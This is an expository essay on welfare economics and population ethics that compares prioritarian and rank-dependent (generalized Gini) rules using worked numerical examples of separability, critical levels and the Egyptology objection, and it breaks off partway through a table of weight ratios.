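# Separability, rank-dependent weighting and the Egyptology objection

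## Two ways of giving more weight to the worse off

Welfare economists and moral philosophers compare possible states of a society by how well off each person would be in them. The simplest method ranks the states by total well-being. Many people object that a total ignores how well-being is distributed. They think a benefit counts for more when it goes to somebody badly off, and two families of rules formalize this idea. Prioritarian rules set the weight of a person's well-being by how well off she is, while rank-dependent rules set it by her place in the order from worst off to best off. The two kinds of rule agree in many cases, but they differ on whether the well-being of people unaffected by a choice can change which option is better. The best-known argument on this point, the Egyptology objection, concerns whether the lives of the ancient Egyptians could affect what anyone ought to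 do today.

### Outcomes as lists of numbers

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a case that Thomas Nagel invented, in which a parent has two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The parent can choose the city, where the ill child could get treatment, or the suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the ill child would from the city. *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit, assigns numbers to how well off the children would be. The healthy child would be at 20 and the ill child at 10 in the city, and they would be at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel still saw a reason to choose the city, and Parfit wanted to know what kind of reason it could be.

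Each figure is a well-being level, a number for how well a person's life goes as a whole. Both the levels and the differences between them must be comparable between people, or it would make no sense to say that the first child stands to gain more. Parfit stipulates that an extra unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever receives it, so someone who goes from 9 to 10 gains about as much as someone who goes from 99 to 100. The units therefore cannot be money, because a thousand dollars usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. The levels already reflect that difference before any rule gives anybody extra weight. Parfit also warns that the figures look more precise than the facts are. Economists often call these numbers utilities, but John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, considers the word ambiguous and blames it for mistakes in both disciplines.

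Once each person has a level, an outcome can be written as a list with one number per person. The city is (20, 10) and the suburb is (25, 9). A social welfare function is a rule that scores each list and ranks the outcomes by their scores. In the *Introduction* to a volume on prioritarian policy analysis, Adler and Norheim (2022) explain that a government would convert each possible result of a policy into a list of levels for the whole population of concern, then use the rule to rank the lists. The lists leave out anything that makes no difference to anyone's level. For simplicity, suppose for now that the same people exist in every outcome.

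### Four conditions on a ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the conditions that writers in this field usually start from. Under the Pareto principle, an outcome is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, so (5, 9) is better than (5, 8). Under anonymity, it does not matter who occupies which level, so (4, 36) and (36, 4) are equally good. Under continuity, a better outcome stays better after small enough changes in people's levels, so if (10, 10) is better than (5, 14), it is still better after both tens are lowered by a small enough amount.

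Continuity excludes leximin, a well-known rule that compares the worst-off people first and considers the next worst off only to break a tie. Leximin ranks (5, 1000) above (5, 6). But if the person at 5 in the first outcome loses any well-being, however little, leximin ranks that outcome below the second, no matter how well off the other person is.

The fourth condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle, gives priority to the worse off. Under this principle, moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if none is lost and the gap between them shrinks. For example, (7, 5) is better than (10, 2) because three units have moved from the first person to the second. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, traces the idea to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. Economists mostly apply it to income, as a test that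 any measure of inequality should pass. Adler's version is stricter than most because it excludes transfers that reverse the two people's order. Anonymity extends the result to those transfers. Moving two units turns (10, 2) into (8, 4), which keeps the order and is therefore an improvement. Moving six units gives (4, 8), which reverses the order but, by anonymity, is exactly as good as (8, 4).

### Three rules and one comparison

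Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the levels of n people. Utilitarianism scores an outcome by the plain sum:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

It meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because (10, 2) and (7, 5) both add up to 12, so the transfer doesn't change the score.

Prioritarianism puts each level through a function g before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being always raises the score, and strictly concave, so that each further unit raises it by less than the unit before. The square root is one example. Different functions give different prioritarian rankings, unless they differ only in the scale or starting point of the score.

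The generalized Gini leaves the levels as they are and weights them by position. Arrange the levels from lowest to highest, and call the lowest w₍₁₎, the next w₍₂₎ and so on. The score is

k₁w₍₁₎ + k₂w₍₂₎ + … + kₙw₍ₙ₎

where the weights are fixed, positive and falling: k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0. People at the same level can go in either order without changing the score.

Now compare (4, 36) with (16, 20), using the square root for g and the weights 2 and 1 for the generalized Gini.

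| Rule | Score of (4, 36) | Score of (16, 20) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 4 + 36 = 40 | 16 + 20 = 36 | (4, 36) |
| Prioritarianism, g(w) = √w | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 4.47 = 8.47 | (16, 20) |
| Generalized Gini, weights 2 and 1 | 2×4 + 36 = 44 | 2×16 + 20 = 52 | (16, 20) |

From the first outcome to the second, the worse-off person gains 12 units and the better-off person loses 16. Four units are lost overall, so this is not a Pigou-Dalton transfer, and the Pigou-Dalton principle alone does not settle the comparison. Both priority rules still reverse the utilitarian ranking. Under the square-root rule, raising the worse-off person from 4 to 16 adds 2 to the score, while lowering the better-off person from 36 to 20 subtracts only about 1.53. Under the generalized Gini, the gain of 12 counts double, so it adds 24, while the loss of 16 counts once.

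How much loss a rule will accept depends on how much priority it gives the worse off. With rank weights of 5 and 4 in place of 2 and 1, the scores are 164 and 160, and (4, 36) again ranks higher. In Nagel's family case, the square-root rule gives the city about 7.63 and the suburb 8, and rank weights of 2 and 1 give 40 and 43, so both rules favour the suburb. A ranking that favours the city needs a more concave function or steeper rank weights. Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson, g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which a larger γ means more priority. A value of γ = ½ gives the same ranking as the square root. At γ = 2 the function is −1/w, and the city narrowly wins, with −0.150 to the suburb's −0.151. A generalized Gini would need to weight the worse-off child more than five times as heavily as the other. Parfit offers no formula for the right amount of priority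 and leaves it to judgement, which seems reasonable for the basic idea, but it means that a single case can seldom count for or against a whole family of rules.

### Absolute level and relative position

The two priority rules reach the same verdict on (16, 20) for different reasons. Parfit compared the first to the effect of altitude on breathing. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on what he called the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", and this depends only on their own level. A benefit to someone badly off would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

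Under the square-root rule, raising a person from 4 to 16 adds 2 to the score, whether her neighbour is at 36 or at 1. Another choice of g could give a different figure, but it would still depend only on where she started and where she ended up. Under the generalized Gini with weights 2 and 1, the value of the same benefit also depends on her neighbour's level. It adds 24 to the score if the neighbour is at 36, because the person who benefits is then the worse off of the two, and 12 if the neighbour is at 1.

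Something similar tends to happen when everyone's level rises by the same amount. Adding 100 to every level in the table makes the choice one between (104, 136) and (116, 120). The square-root rule now agrees with utilitarianism in ranking the first outcome higher, 21.86 to 21.72, because nobody is badly off by the standards of the first example and the rule gives little extra weight to the worse off person. The generalized Gini still ranks the more equal outcome higher, 352 to 344, by the same margin as before. This second test is less reliable than the first because some prioritarian rules pass it too. If g(w) = −e^(−βw) with β above zero, which economists call the Kolm-Pollak form, adding the same amount to everyone never changes a ranking.

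Parfit took a concern with relative position to be the mark of an egalitarian, someone who thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. In *Relative Priority*, Lara Buchak denies that this concern requires egalitarianism. On her view, relative prioritarianism, the good of the worse off weighs more heavily because they are worse off than others, but inequality is not bad in itself. She compares an outcome in which Ann is at 200, Bob at 100 and Cecil at 300 with one in which all three are at 200. Both outcomes total 600. With rank weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off, the unequal outcome scores 1,400 and the equal one 1,800. Buchak attributes the whole difference to how much each person's good contributes to the overall good, with no separate penalty for inequality.

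### The word "prioritarian"

Economists and philosophers use "prioritarian" in slightly different senses. Economists seldom use the word, as Adler and Norheim point out, although the prioritarian formula has been part of their work on taxation and inequality since about 1970. Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, introduce it as the philosophers' name for an approach on which inequality in well-being lowers social welfare. That description also fits the generalized Gini, and Brunori and his coauthors reach the sum of g(w) only by adding further axioms.

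Philosophers often use the word "prioritarianism" for a reason to rank outcomes in a certain way. *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority* (Voorhoeve 2015) defines it as the view that a person's welfare has diminishing marginal moral value, and that this value depends only on her own level of welfare. It defines egalitarianism as the view that when it is unfair for one person to fare worse than another, that unfairness makes the outcome worse. However, *Equality versus Priority* (Fleurbaey 2015) argues that some egalitarians and some prioritarians may rank outcomes identically and differ only in their reasons for the ranking.

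A theorem reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him. If a ranking depends only on the pattern of well-being and meets the Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and continuity conditions, its score can always be rewritten as total well-being minus a measure of inequality. In the worked example, dividing the generalized Gini scores by 1.5, which changes no ranking, gives the total minus a third of the gap between the two people: 29.3 for (4, 36) and 34.7 for (16, 20). The square-root rule first requires finding the level of well-being that would give the same score if both people had it. That level is 16 for (4, 36) and about 17.94 for (16, 20). Doubling those levels gives 32 and 35.89, which are the original totals of 40 and 36 minus 8 and 0.11. An egalitarian could read these deductions as measuring how bad the inequality is, and so adopt the square-root rule without giving up egalitarianism.

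So we cannot infer the motive from the formula, and the comparison between the two families depends on the formula. *Equality versus Priority* (Broome 2015) distinguishes the two views in this way, holding that both give value to equality but only prioritarianism has an additively separable value function, one that adds up a separate term for each person. Other labels do not follow this distinction. Buchak calls the standard view absolute prioritarianism and her own relative prioritarianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "extended prioritarian" for every ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton within the usual framework, including the generalized Gini. The least confusing option is to use "prioritarianism" narrowly, for the ranking of outcomes by the sum of g(w), whatever anyone's reason for adopting it. The generalized Gini is then a rank-dependent rule, and "relative prioritarianism"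 is the name of Buchak's case for using such a rule.

Both rules satisfy Pareto, anonymity, continuity and Pigou-Dalton, so these conditions cannot decide between them. The difference appears when we add a third person to the worked example who is equally well off in both outcomes, (4, 36) and (16, 20). In a prioritarian sum, she contributes the same term to both scores, so she cannot affect which is higher. In a rank-dependent rule, she takes a place in the order, and the weights of the other two may depend on that place. Choosing between the rules therefore depends partly on whether someone unaffected by a choice should be able to change which outcome is judged better.

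## Separability and what it implies

A rule is separable if its ranking of two outcomes never depends on the levels of unaffected people, those who are equally well off in both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state this condition formally, under the name "independence of the utilities of unconcerned individuals". Split a population into any two groups. Let x and y be possible lists of levels for one group, and let p and q be possible lists for the other. Then

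(x, p) is at least as good as (y, p) if and only if (x, q) is at least as good as (y, q).

The choice between (x, p) and (y, p) does not affect anyone whose level appears in p. Changing p to q may make both outcomes much better or much worse, but it cannot change which is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four people. The third and fourth people are at 5 in both (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 3, 5, 5). If (5, 5, 5, 5) is better, separability implies that it remains better when the third person is at 80 and the fourth at 30 in both outcomes, so (5, 5, 80, 30) must be better than (10, 3, 80, 30). Separability doesn't determine which of the original outcomes is better, and the rules from the previous section rank them differently. The scores below use weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the generalized Gini.

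| Rule | (5, 5, 5, 5) | (10, 3, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 80, 30) | (10, 3, 80, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 20 | 23 | 120 | 123 |
| Prioritarianism, g(w) = √w | 8.94 | 9.37 | 18.89 | 19.32 |
| Prioritarianism, g(w) = −1/w | −0.800 | −0.833 | −0.446 | −0.479 |
| Generalized Gini | 50 | 47 | 175 | 182 |

Utilitarianism and the square-root rule rank (10, 3) above (5, 5) whatever the other two people's levels are. The steeper function −1/w ranks (5, 5) above (10, 3) in both cases. Under all three rules, the gap between the scores stays the same when the unaffected people's levels change. The generalized Gini reverses its ranking from one case to the other.

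### Why the condition needs three people

With only two people, separability adds nothing to the Pareto principle. If a choice affects only one of them, the outcome in which she is better off is better by Pareto, whatever the other person's level. If it affects both, separability requires nothing, because there is no unaffected person. So the generalized Gini satisfies separability in a world of two people.

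The generalized Gini does so without being a sum of g(w). With weights 2 and 1, a small gain to the worse-off person always counts twice as much as an equal gain to the better-off person. Suppose some smooth function g produced the same ranking. To match it for people at levels 1 and 2, g would have to be twice as steep at 1 as at 2, and to match it for people at 2 and 3, twice as steep at 2 as at 3. So g would be four times as steep at 1 as at 3. But for people at 1 and 3, the worse-off person's gain still counts only twice as much under the generalized Gini, so no such g exists.

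With three people, by contrast, two may have conflicting interests when the third is unaffected, and the Pareto principle does not resolve such conflicts. Separability then rules out many rankings that Pareto allows.

### From separability to a sum

Blackorby and colleagues prove the central result, which has older versions by Marcus Fleming in 1952 and Gérard Debreu in 1960. With at least three people, a complete and transitive ranking satisfies Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability if and only if it ranks outcomes by

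g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

for some continuous and strictly increasing function g. They call these rules generalized utilitarian.

The proof starts from Debreu's 1954 theorem that every continuous ranking of such lists has a continuous score. Pareto means that the score rises with each person's level, and anonymity means that it doesn't depend on who has which level. Under separability, we can rank the possible levels of any group without knowing anyone else's level. Many of these groups overlap, as the group of persons 1 and 2 does with the group of persons 2 and 3. In 1968, the economist W. M. Gorman showed that because of these overlaps, the score must have the form H(g₁(w₁) + … + gₙ(wₙ)), with H increasing. We can drop H to leave a sum, since H changes the scores but not their order. By anonymity, we can also use the same g for everyone.

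A smooth score gives the simplest illustration of why that overlap matters. Three people are at levels a, b and c. If a small gain at a counts 1.5 times as much as one at b, and a gain at b counts twice as much as one at c, then a gain at a must count three times as much as one at c. Under separability, each of these ratios depends only on the two levels involved, because a trade between two people does not affect the third. The ratios must therefore multiply consistently across all levels. The two-person Gini fails this test because it gives a ratio of 2 for levels 1 and 2, 2 for levels 2 and 3, and 2 rather than 4 for levels 1 and 3. Ratios that multiply consistently must come from a single schedule that gives each level its own weight, and that schedule is the slope of g.

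Blackorby and colleagues also reach the sum through what they call the population substitution principle. Under this principle, giving everyone in a group the single level that would be equally good for that group leaves the overall value unchanged, whoever else exists. For example, the square-root rule in the previous section gave (4, 36) the same score as (16, 16), so (4, 36, 50) is exactly as good as (16, 16, 50). Together with Pareto, anonymity and continuity, the principle yields a sum of g(w) with the same g for populations of every size, which separability within each size does not guarantee.

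None of this favours the worse off. The function g could be a straight line, which gives utilitarianism, or it could curve upwards, so that gains to the better off count for more. The Pigou-Dalton principle excludes both. Moving d units from someone at b to someone worse off at a improves the sum only if

g(a + d) − g(a) > g(b) − g(b − d).

For this to hold for every such transfer, g must be strictly concave, which makes the ranking prioritarian.

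Separability and Pigou-Dalton thus play different roles in the argument for prioritarianism, and Adler complains that prioritarians often don't distinguish them clearly. Neither implies the other, since utilitarianism is separable but indifferent to transfers, while the generalized Gini favours transfers but is not separable. Adler accepts both but considers separability more contestable, and in his 2013 article he defends Pigou-Dalton without relying on separability.

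### Which rules meet which conditions

The table adds three rules to those already introduced. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person. A sufficientarian rule ranks outcomes first by how people fare up to some threshold, with priority to the worse off, and breaks ties by the plain sum of well-being above it. Threshold prioritarianism is similar, but also gives priority to the worse off among people above the threshold. All seven rules satisfy anonymity.

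| Rule | Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sufficientarian rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Threshold prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Leximin is separable, although it works by position, as the generalized Gini does. It can also be described without positions, because the better of two outcomes is the one with fewer people at the lowest level where the numbers differ. Someone unaffected adds one to the count at the same level in both outcomes, so she can never create or remove a difference. Maximin is not separable. If an unaffected person is at the bottom of both outcomes, maximin ranks the outcomes as equally good, whatever happens to everybody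 else.

The theorem therefore depends on continuity. Without it, separability and Pigou-Dalton allow leximin as well as much milder rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that ranks outcomes by a sum of g(w) and breaks ties with a sum that uses a different concave function. This rule is separable and discontinuous but, unlike leximin, gives nobody absolute priority. So someone who rejects continuity but keeps separability can stay close to prioritarianism.

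The generalized Gini satisfies a weaker condition than separability, which Sakamoto (2021) calls rank-separability in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*. This condition applies to positions in the order instead of people. If a given position, such as second from the bottom, has the same level in both outcomes, then that level cannot affect how the outcomes are ranked. In the four-person example, the second position is at 5 in both (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 3, 5, 5). Once the unaffected people move to 80 and 30, it is at 5 in one outcome and 10 in the other. Rank-separability therefore does not require the two comparisons to agree, so the generalized Gini can reverse its ranking.

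Sakamoto settles for the weaker condition because of how well-being might be measured. The zero and the unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary, and the same might be true of well-being. If so, adding 100 to every level, or doubling every level, would only redescribe the same facts, and no ranking should change. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that only utilitarianism and leximin meet this requirement along with anonymity, Pareto, separability and a minimal preference for equality. The square-root rule fails it, because adding 100 to every level reverses the rule's ranking of (4, 36) and (16, 20). Sakamoto considers it reasonable to give up separability, because utilitarianism ignores distribution and leximin ignores almost everything else. Giving it up allows the generalized Gini, which John Weymark proposed in 1981 and whose rankings never change when the zero or the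 unit does.

A prioritarian can answer that this requirement mishandles units, and Sakamoto goes on to supply the materials for that answer. Suppose a rule ranks incomes in dollars, and a dollar is worth 100 yen. Applying the same formula to yen could change the ranking, so we would divide the yen figures by 100 inside g to keep it the same. Likewise, a prioritarian can specify what the numbers for well-being stand for and then choose g to suit. This requires facts about well-being that make one choice of g more reasonable than another, so prioritarianism requires more of the measurement of well-being than the generalized Gini does.

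### When different people exist

So far everyone has existed in every outcome. Many choices also affect who will exist, and then an unaffected person is someone who exists in both outcomes and is equally well off in both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, distinguish three conditions that writers often run together:

- Separability for a fixed population, which they call same-number independence, applies only when the two outcomes contain equally many people.
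- Utility independence applies to outcomes of any size. The levels of unaffected people cannot change the ranking, but their number can.
- Existence independence excludes the number as well. The ranking stays the same if we leave the unaffected people out altogether.

In the notation used earlier, existence independence means that (x, p) is at least as good as (y, p) if and only if x is at least as good as y, even if x and y contain different numbers of people. It implies utility independence, which implies separability for a fixed population.

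Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being. It is separable for a fixed population, because dividing every total by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But suppose nine people have already lived and a tenth would live at a well-being level of 60. If the nine lived at 50, the new life raises the average from 50 to 51 and makes the outcome better. If they lived at 70, it lowers the average from 70 to 69 and makes the outcome worse. The nine are equally well off whether or not the tenth person exists, yet their level determines whether her existence is an improvement. Average utilitarianism therefore fails utility independence, and existence independence with it.

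Giving priority to the worse off, by making g concave, does not secure existence independence. Average prioritarianism divides the sum of g(w) by the number of people. With the square root for g, the new life at 60 raises the average from 7.07 to 7.14 if the other nine lived at 50, and lowers it from 8.37 to 8.30 if they lived at 70. Any other increasing function would have the same effect, because g(60) always lies between g(50) and g(70). If we add up the values of g(w) without dividing, the new life contributes about 7.75 in either case, so existence independence comes from adding.

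Another case from Blackorby and colleagues shows the difference between utility independence and existence independence. A parent with a disabled child can spend resources on the child's care, which would put the parent at 6 and the child at 5. Alternatively, the parent can have a second child and spend the resources on that child, which would put the parent at 6, the disabled child at 0 and the second child at 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead and equally well off either way.

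A rule could require each new life to reach a certain level of wellbeing to improve the outcome, and that level could depend on how many people there already are. Suppose it is zero if there are no more than three and 9 if there are four or more. With Euclid included, the second child is the fourth person, and the rule ranks having that child higher, by 12 to 11. Euclid's own level is added to both sides, so it makes no difference. But if historians discover that Euclid had an identical twin, the second child is the fifth person, and the rule deducts 9 from the value of having that child. Caring for the disabled child then ranks higher, by 11 to 3, with the twins' levels added to both sides. The parent therefore needs to know whether Euclid had a twin, though not how well either of them lived.

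### Ignoring only the dead

Someone might think that these conditions cover too many people. Perhaps the lives of people long dead should not affect what we do, but the lives of our contemporaries should, even when our choice does not change them. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) proposed a condition that covers only the dead, which they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Their model allows birth dates and lengths of life to vary along with well-being. Under this condition, the ranking of two outcomes cannot depend on how well off people were if their lives are already over and they had the same birth date, length of life and lifetime well-being in both outcomes.

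The 1999 survey by Blackorby and colleagues shows that, with a fixed population, this apparently modest condition is as strong as full separability. The proof needs only one further premise, which is part of Pareto applied across time. Under this premise, two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime level in both, regardless of when or how long they live. For any group of unaffected people, including people alive today, we can imagine versions of the outcomes in which the group is born in period 1 and dies before period 2, everyone else is born in period 2, and all lifetime levels stay the same. By the premise, each imagined outcome is exactly as good as the original. The unaffected people are dead in period 2, so by the condition their levels cannot affect the ranking of the imagined outcomes, and therefore cannot affect the ranking of the originals.

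This makes it difficult to disregard the ancient Egyptians while taking unaffected contemporaries into account. Doing so requires rejecting the premise and letting the timing of lives matter in itself, even when everyone's lifetime well-being is the same. The 1995 paper applies the condition to populations of varying size, where it leads to a specific family of rules and excludes giving less weight to well-being because it comes later.

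### Critical levels

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, had introduced that family as critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Its members score an outcome by

[g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)],

where g is continuous and increasing, as before, and c is a fixed number, the critical level. Adding a person at exactly c, with everyone else unaffected, leaves the outcome neither better nor worse. A life above c improves it, and a life below c makes it worse. When two outcomes contain equally many people, the deductions are equal and cancel out, which is why the question of a critical level did not come up earlier.

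Existence independence explains why c has to be fixed. If adding someone at level c to one population is neither good nor bad, the same must be true for every other population, because the existing people are unaffected and the verdict cannot depend on how many of them there are or how well off they are. Under average utilitarianism, the critical level is the average of the existing population, so it varies. In the example with nine past lives, it was 50 in one case and 70 in the other, so adding a life at 60 would be good in the first case and bad in the second.

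Blackorby and colleagues (2001) report that no other rules satisfy existence independence together with Pareto, anonymity, continuity and the assumption that every population has a critical level. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) describe the same family as the rules that remain if we accept full separability, between all pairs of individuals, in populations of any size. Total utilitarianism belongs to this family, with a straight line for g and a critical level of zero, the level of a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Versions of prioritarianism also belong to it, with a strictly concave g.

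The choice of c can determine which of the parent's options is better. If g is a straight line, caring for the disabled child scores 11 − 2c and having another child scores 12 − 3c, so caring for the disabled child is better if c is above 1. If g is the square root, that threshold falls to about 0.05, because the disabled child's gain from 0 to 5 counts for more. Euclid and his twin don't affect the comparison, because each adds the same amount to both scores.

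However, every choice of c has a drawback. If c is zero, the family implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A concave g makes this worse. Under the square-root rule, ten people at 100 score 100, while 200 people at 1 score 200, although the larger population has only a fifth of the total well-being. Raising c above zero avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with good lives. With a straight line for g and a critical level of 30, one person at −30 scores −60, while four people at 10 score −80.

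Blackorby and colleagues prove that this dilemma arises whatever the details of the formula. Given their basic conditions, any rule that satisfies even utility independence implies at least one of the two conclusions, unless it sometimes counts adding a life not worth living as an improvement. They keep existence independence, choose a positive critical level and accept the Sadistic Conclusion. Their main defence is that a life below the critical level already counts against an outcome on this view, so it is unsurprising that enough such lives can outweigh a single very bad one. That will persuade only people who already find a positive critical level plausible. Anyone who finds both conclusions intolerable has a reason to doubt existence independence. They do not yet have a reason to doubt separability for a fixed population, because many rules that avoid both conclusions still satisfy it.

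## How rank-dependent weights make unaffected people count

Under the generalized Gini, each person's weight depends on their rank by well-being, so someone unaffected by a choice can change how much other people's gains and losses count. Whether she does depends on the weights and on whether she is worse off than the people affected, better off than them, or between them.

### Weymark's rule

Weymark (1981) proposed the rule in *Generalized gini inequality indices* as a broader family built around the Gini index, the most familiar measure of income inequality. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so weights of 6, 4 and 2 rank outcomes the same way as 3, 2 and 1.

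In 1988, Udo Ebert found a set of axioms that single out this rule. Sakamoto lists them as Pareto, anonymity, continuity, Pigou-Dalton, rank-separability, and the requirement that changing the zero or the unit of well-being never changes a ranking. Rank-separability is the weaker condition that lets us ignore any position in the order that has the same level of well-being in both outcomes.

We can see what each axiom contributes by building the formula in stages. With at least three people, rank-separability, Pareto and continuity lead to a sum with a separate increasing function for each position:

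g₁(w₍₁₎) + g₂(w₍₂₎) + … + gₙ(w₍ₙ₎)

A prioritarian sum is the case in which all these functions are the same concave curve. Some curved functions meet the requirement about the zero and others meet the one about the unit, but only straight lines meet both, so each position has a constant weight. Pareto makes the weights positive, and Pigou-Dalton makes them decrease from the worst-off position to the best-off.

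Anyone who drops the requirement about the zero and the unit can combine the two kinds of priority by applying a concave g to each person's level and multiplying the result by a rank weight. Sakamoto calls this rank-weighted generalized utilitarianism. It depends both on how badly off people are and on how they rank relative to others, and its rank weights still make it non-separable.

### The ordinary Gini and its relatives

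*The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (Greselin, Pellegrino and Vernizzi, 2020) gives the social welfare function for the ordinary Gini index. The function multiplies the mean by one minus the index. The paper is about income, but the formula works equally well for levels of well-being.

Take Ann at 200, Bob at 100 and Cecil at 300, the distribution that Buchak used. The mean is 200. To find the Gini index, take the average difference between two people over all nine ordered pairs, including each person paired with herself, then halve it and divide by the mean. The average difference is 88.9, so the index is 0.222 and the score is 200 × 0.778 = 155.6. Rank weights of 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 9, give the same score:

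(5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300) / 9 = 155.6

The index depends on where zero lies because its formula divides by the mean. The score does not have this problem, since multiplying by the mean cancels the division and leaves the mean minus half the average difference. If Ann, Bob and Cecil each gain 100, the index falls to 0.148 and the score rises by exactly 100.

In a large population, someone with a fraction t of people below her has a weight of 2(1 − t). This weight is close to 2 for the worst off, 1 for the median person and close to 0 for the best off. Greselin and colleagues derive these weights from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest 10% of the population, the poorest 20% and so on up to 100%. Multiplying the curve by mean income gives a running total, and twice the area under it is the Gini score. Someone with 30% of the population below her enters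 the running total at 30% and stays in it up to 100%. Her income counts over 70% of the range, and doubling this gives her a weight of 1.4.

The rule can also be written in terms of population shares, which gives one formula for populations of any size. Let I(p) be the importance of the best-off share p of the population, where I(0) = 0, I(1) = 1 and I is convex, so that it rises slowly at first and then faster. The weight of a group at one level is

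I(share at least as well off as the group) − I(share better off than the group).

The ordinary Gini uses I(p) = p². With three people, the worst off has a weight of 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, the next has 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, and the best off has 1/9. Adding up layers of well-being gives the same score. In the example, all three people have the first 100 units, which count in full. Two-thirds of them have the next 100, which count for 4/9, and one-third has the last 100, which count for 1/9. The sum is 100 + 44.4 + 11.1, which is again 155.6.

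Replacing p² with a higher power gives more priority to the worse off. Economists call the resulting rules extended Ginis. Their weights are (s + 1)(1 − t)^s, where s can be any positive number and s = 1 gives the ordinary Gini. At s = 0 everyone would have the same weight, as under utilitarianism. At s = 9, the worst off of three people has 98.3% of the total weight, the middle person 1.7%, and the best off less than 0.002%. As s grows without limit, the score approaches the worst-off person's level, which is the score maximin uses. Unlike maximin, every extended Gini gives everyone some weight and so satisfies Pareto. For any two outcomes that leximin ranks, an extended Gini with a large enough s ranks them the same way.

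### Able, Baker and Rick

A three-person case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how these weights violate separability. Able's well-being is 50 in outcome x and 54 in outcome y, and Baker's is 100 in x and 90 in y. Rick lives far away from both and is equally well off in both outcomes. The weights are 3, 2 and 1.

| | x, with Rick at 70 | y, with Rick at 70 | x, with Rick at 10 | y, with Rick at 10 |
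|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 50 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| Baker | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Rick | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Score | 390 | 392 | 230 | 228 |

If Rick is at 70, y is better. If he is at 10, x is better.

In y, Able has 4 more units than in x and Baker has 10 fewer, so y is better only if a unit for Able counts more than 2.5 times as much as a unit for Baker. With Rick at 70, Able is the worst off and has a weight of 3, while Baker is the best off and has a weight of 1. Able's gain adds 12 to the score and Baker's loss subtracts 10, so y is better. With Rick at 10, Able is in the middle and has a weight of 2, while Baker's weight is still 1. Able's gain now adds only 8, which is less than the 10 Baker's loss subtracts, so y is worse.

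A prioritarian might choose either outcome, but Rick's level would not affect the choice. Whatever his level, the square-root rule ranks x higher and the steeper function −1/w ranks y higher.

Rick affects the comparison only through his place in the order. If he is anywhere from 54 to 90, y is better by 2, and if he is at 50 or below, x is better by 2. Between those ranges the margin changes gradually, because Able's rise from 50 to 54 takes him past Rick. With Rick at 52, Able's first two units count three times each and the next two count twice each, which adds 10 and cancels Baker's loss. Baker similarly drops past Rick if Rick is between 90 and 100, and the outcomes tie again when Rick is at 92. So y is better if Rick is between 52 and 92, and x is better if he is below 52 or above 92.

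The change from one verdict to the other is gradual only because Able gains as much as 4 units. Suppose Able stood to gain 0.04 and Baker to lose 0.1, which is the same ratio of 2.5 to 1. Moving Rick from 49.99 to 50.05 would then reverse the ranking. The generalized Gini is continuous, so small changes in people's levels change the scores only slightly. But when the scores are already close, a slight change in an unaffected person's well-being can decide which is higher.

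Other non-separable rules give unaffected people more influence than the generalized Gini does. The inequality index that Michele Zenga proposed in 2007 compares the mean income of the poorest part of the population with the mean income of the rest. Greselin and colleagues show that in the matching social welfare function, a person's weight depends partly on the average income of the people above her. If someone at the top becomes richer, other people's weights change even though everybody keeps the same rank. The generalized Gini prevents this by fixing the weights in advance.

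### Which unaffected people matter

In a population of three, Rick can be below both Able and Baker, between them, or above both. The table gives the ratio of Able's weight to Baker's in each case, for four sets of weights.

| Weights | Rick below both | Rick between them | Rick above both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 (geometric) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
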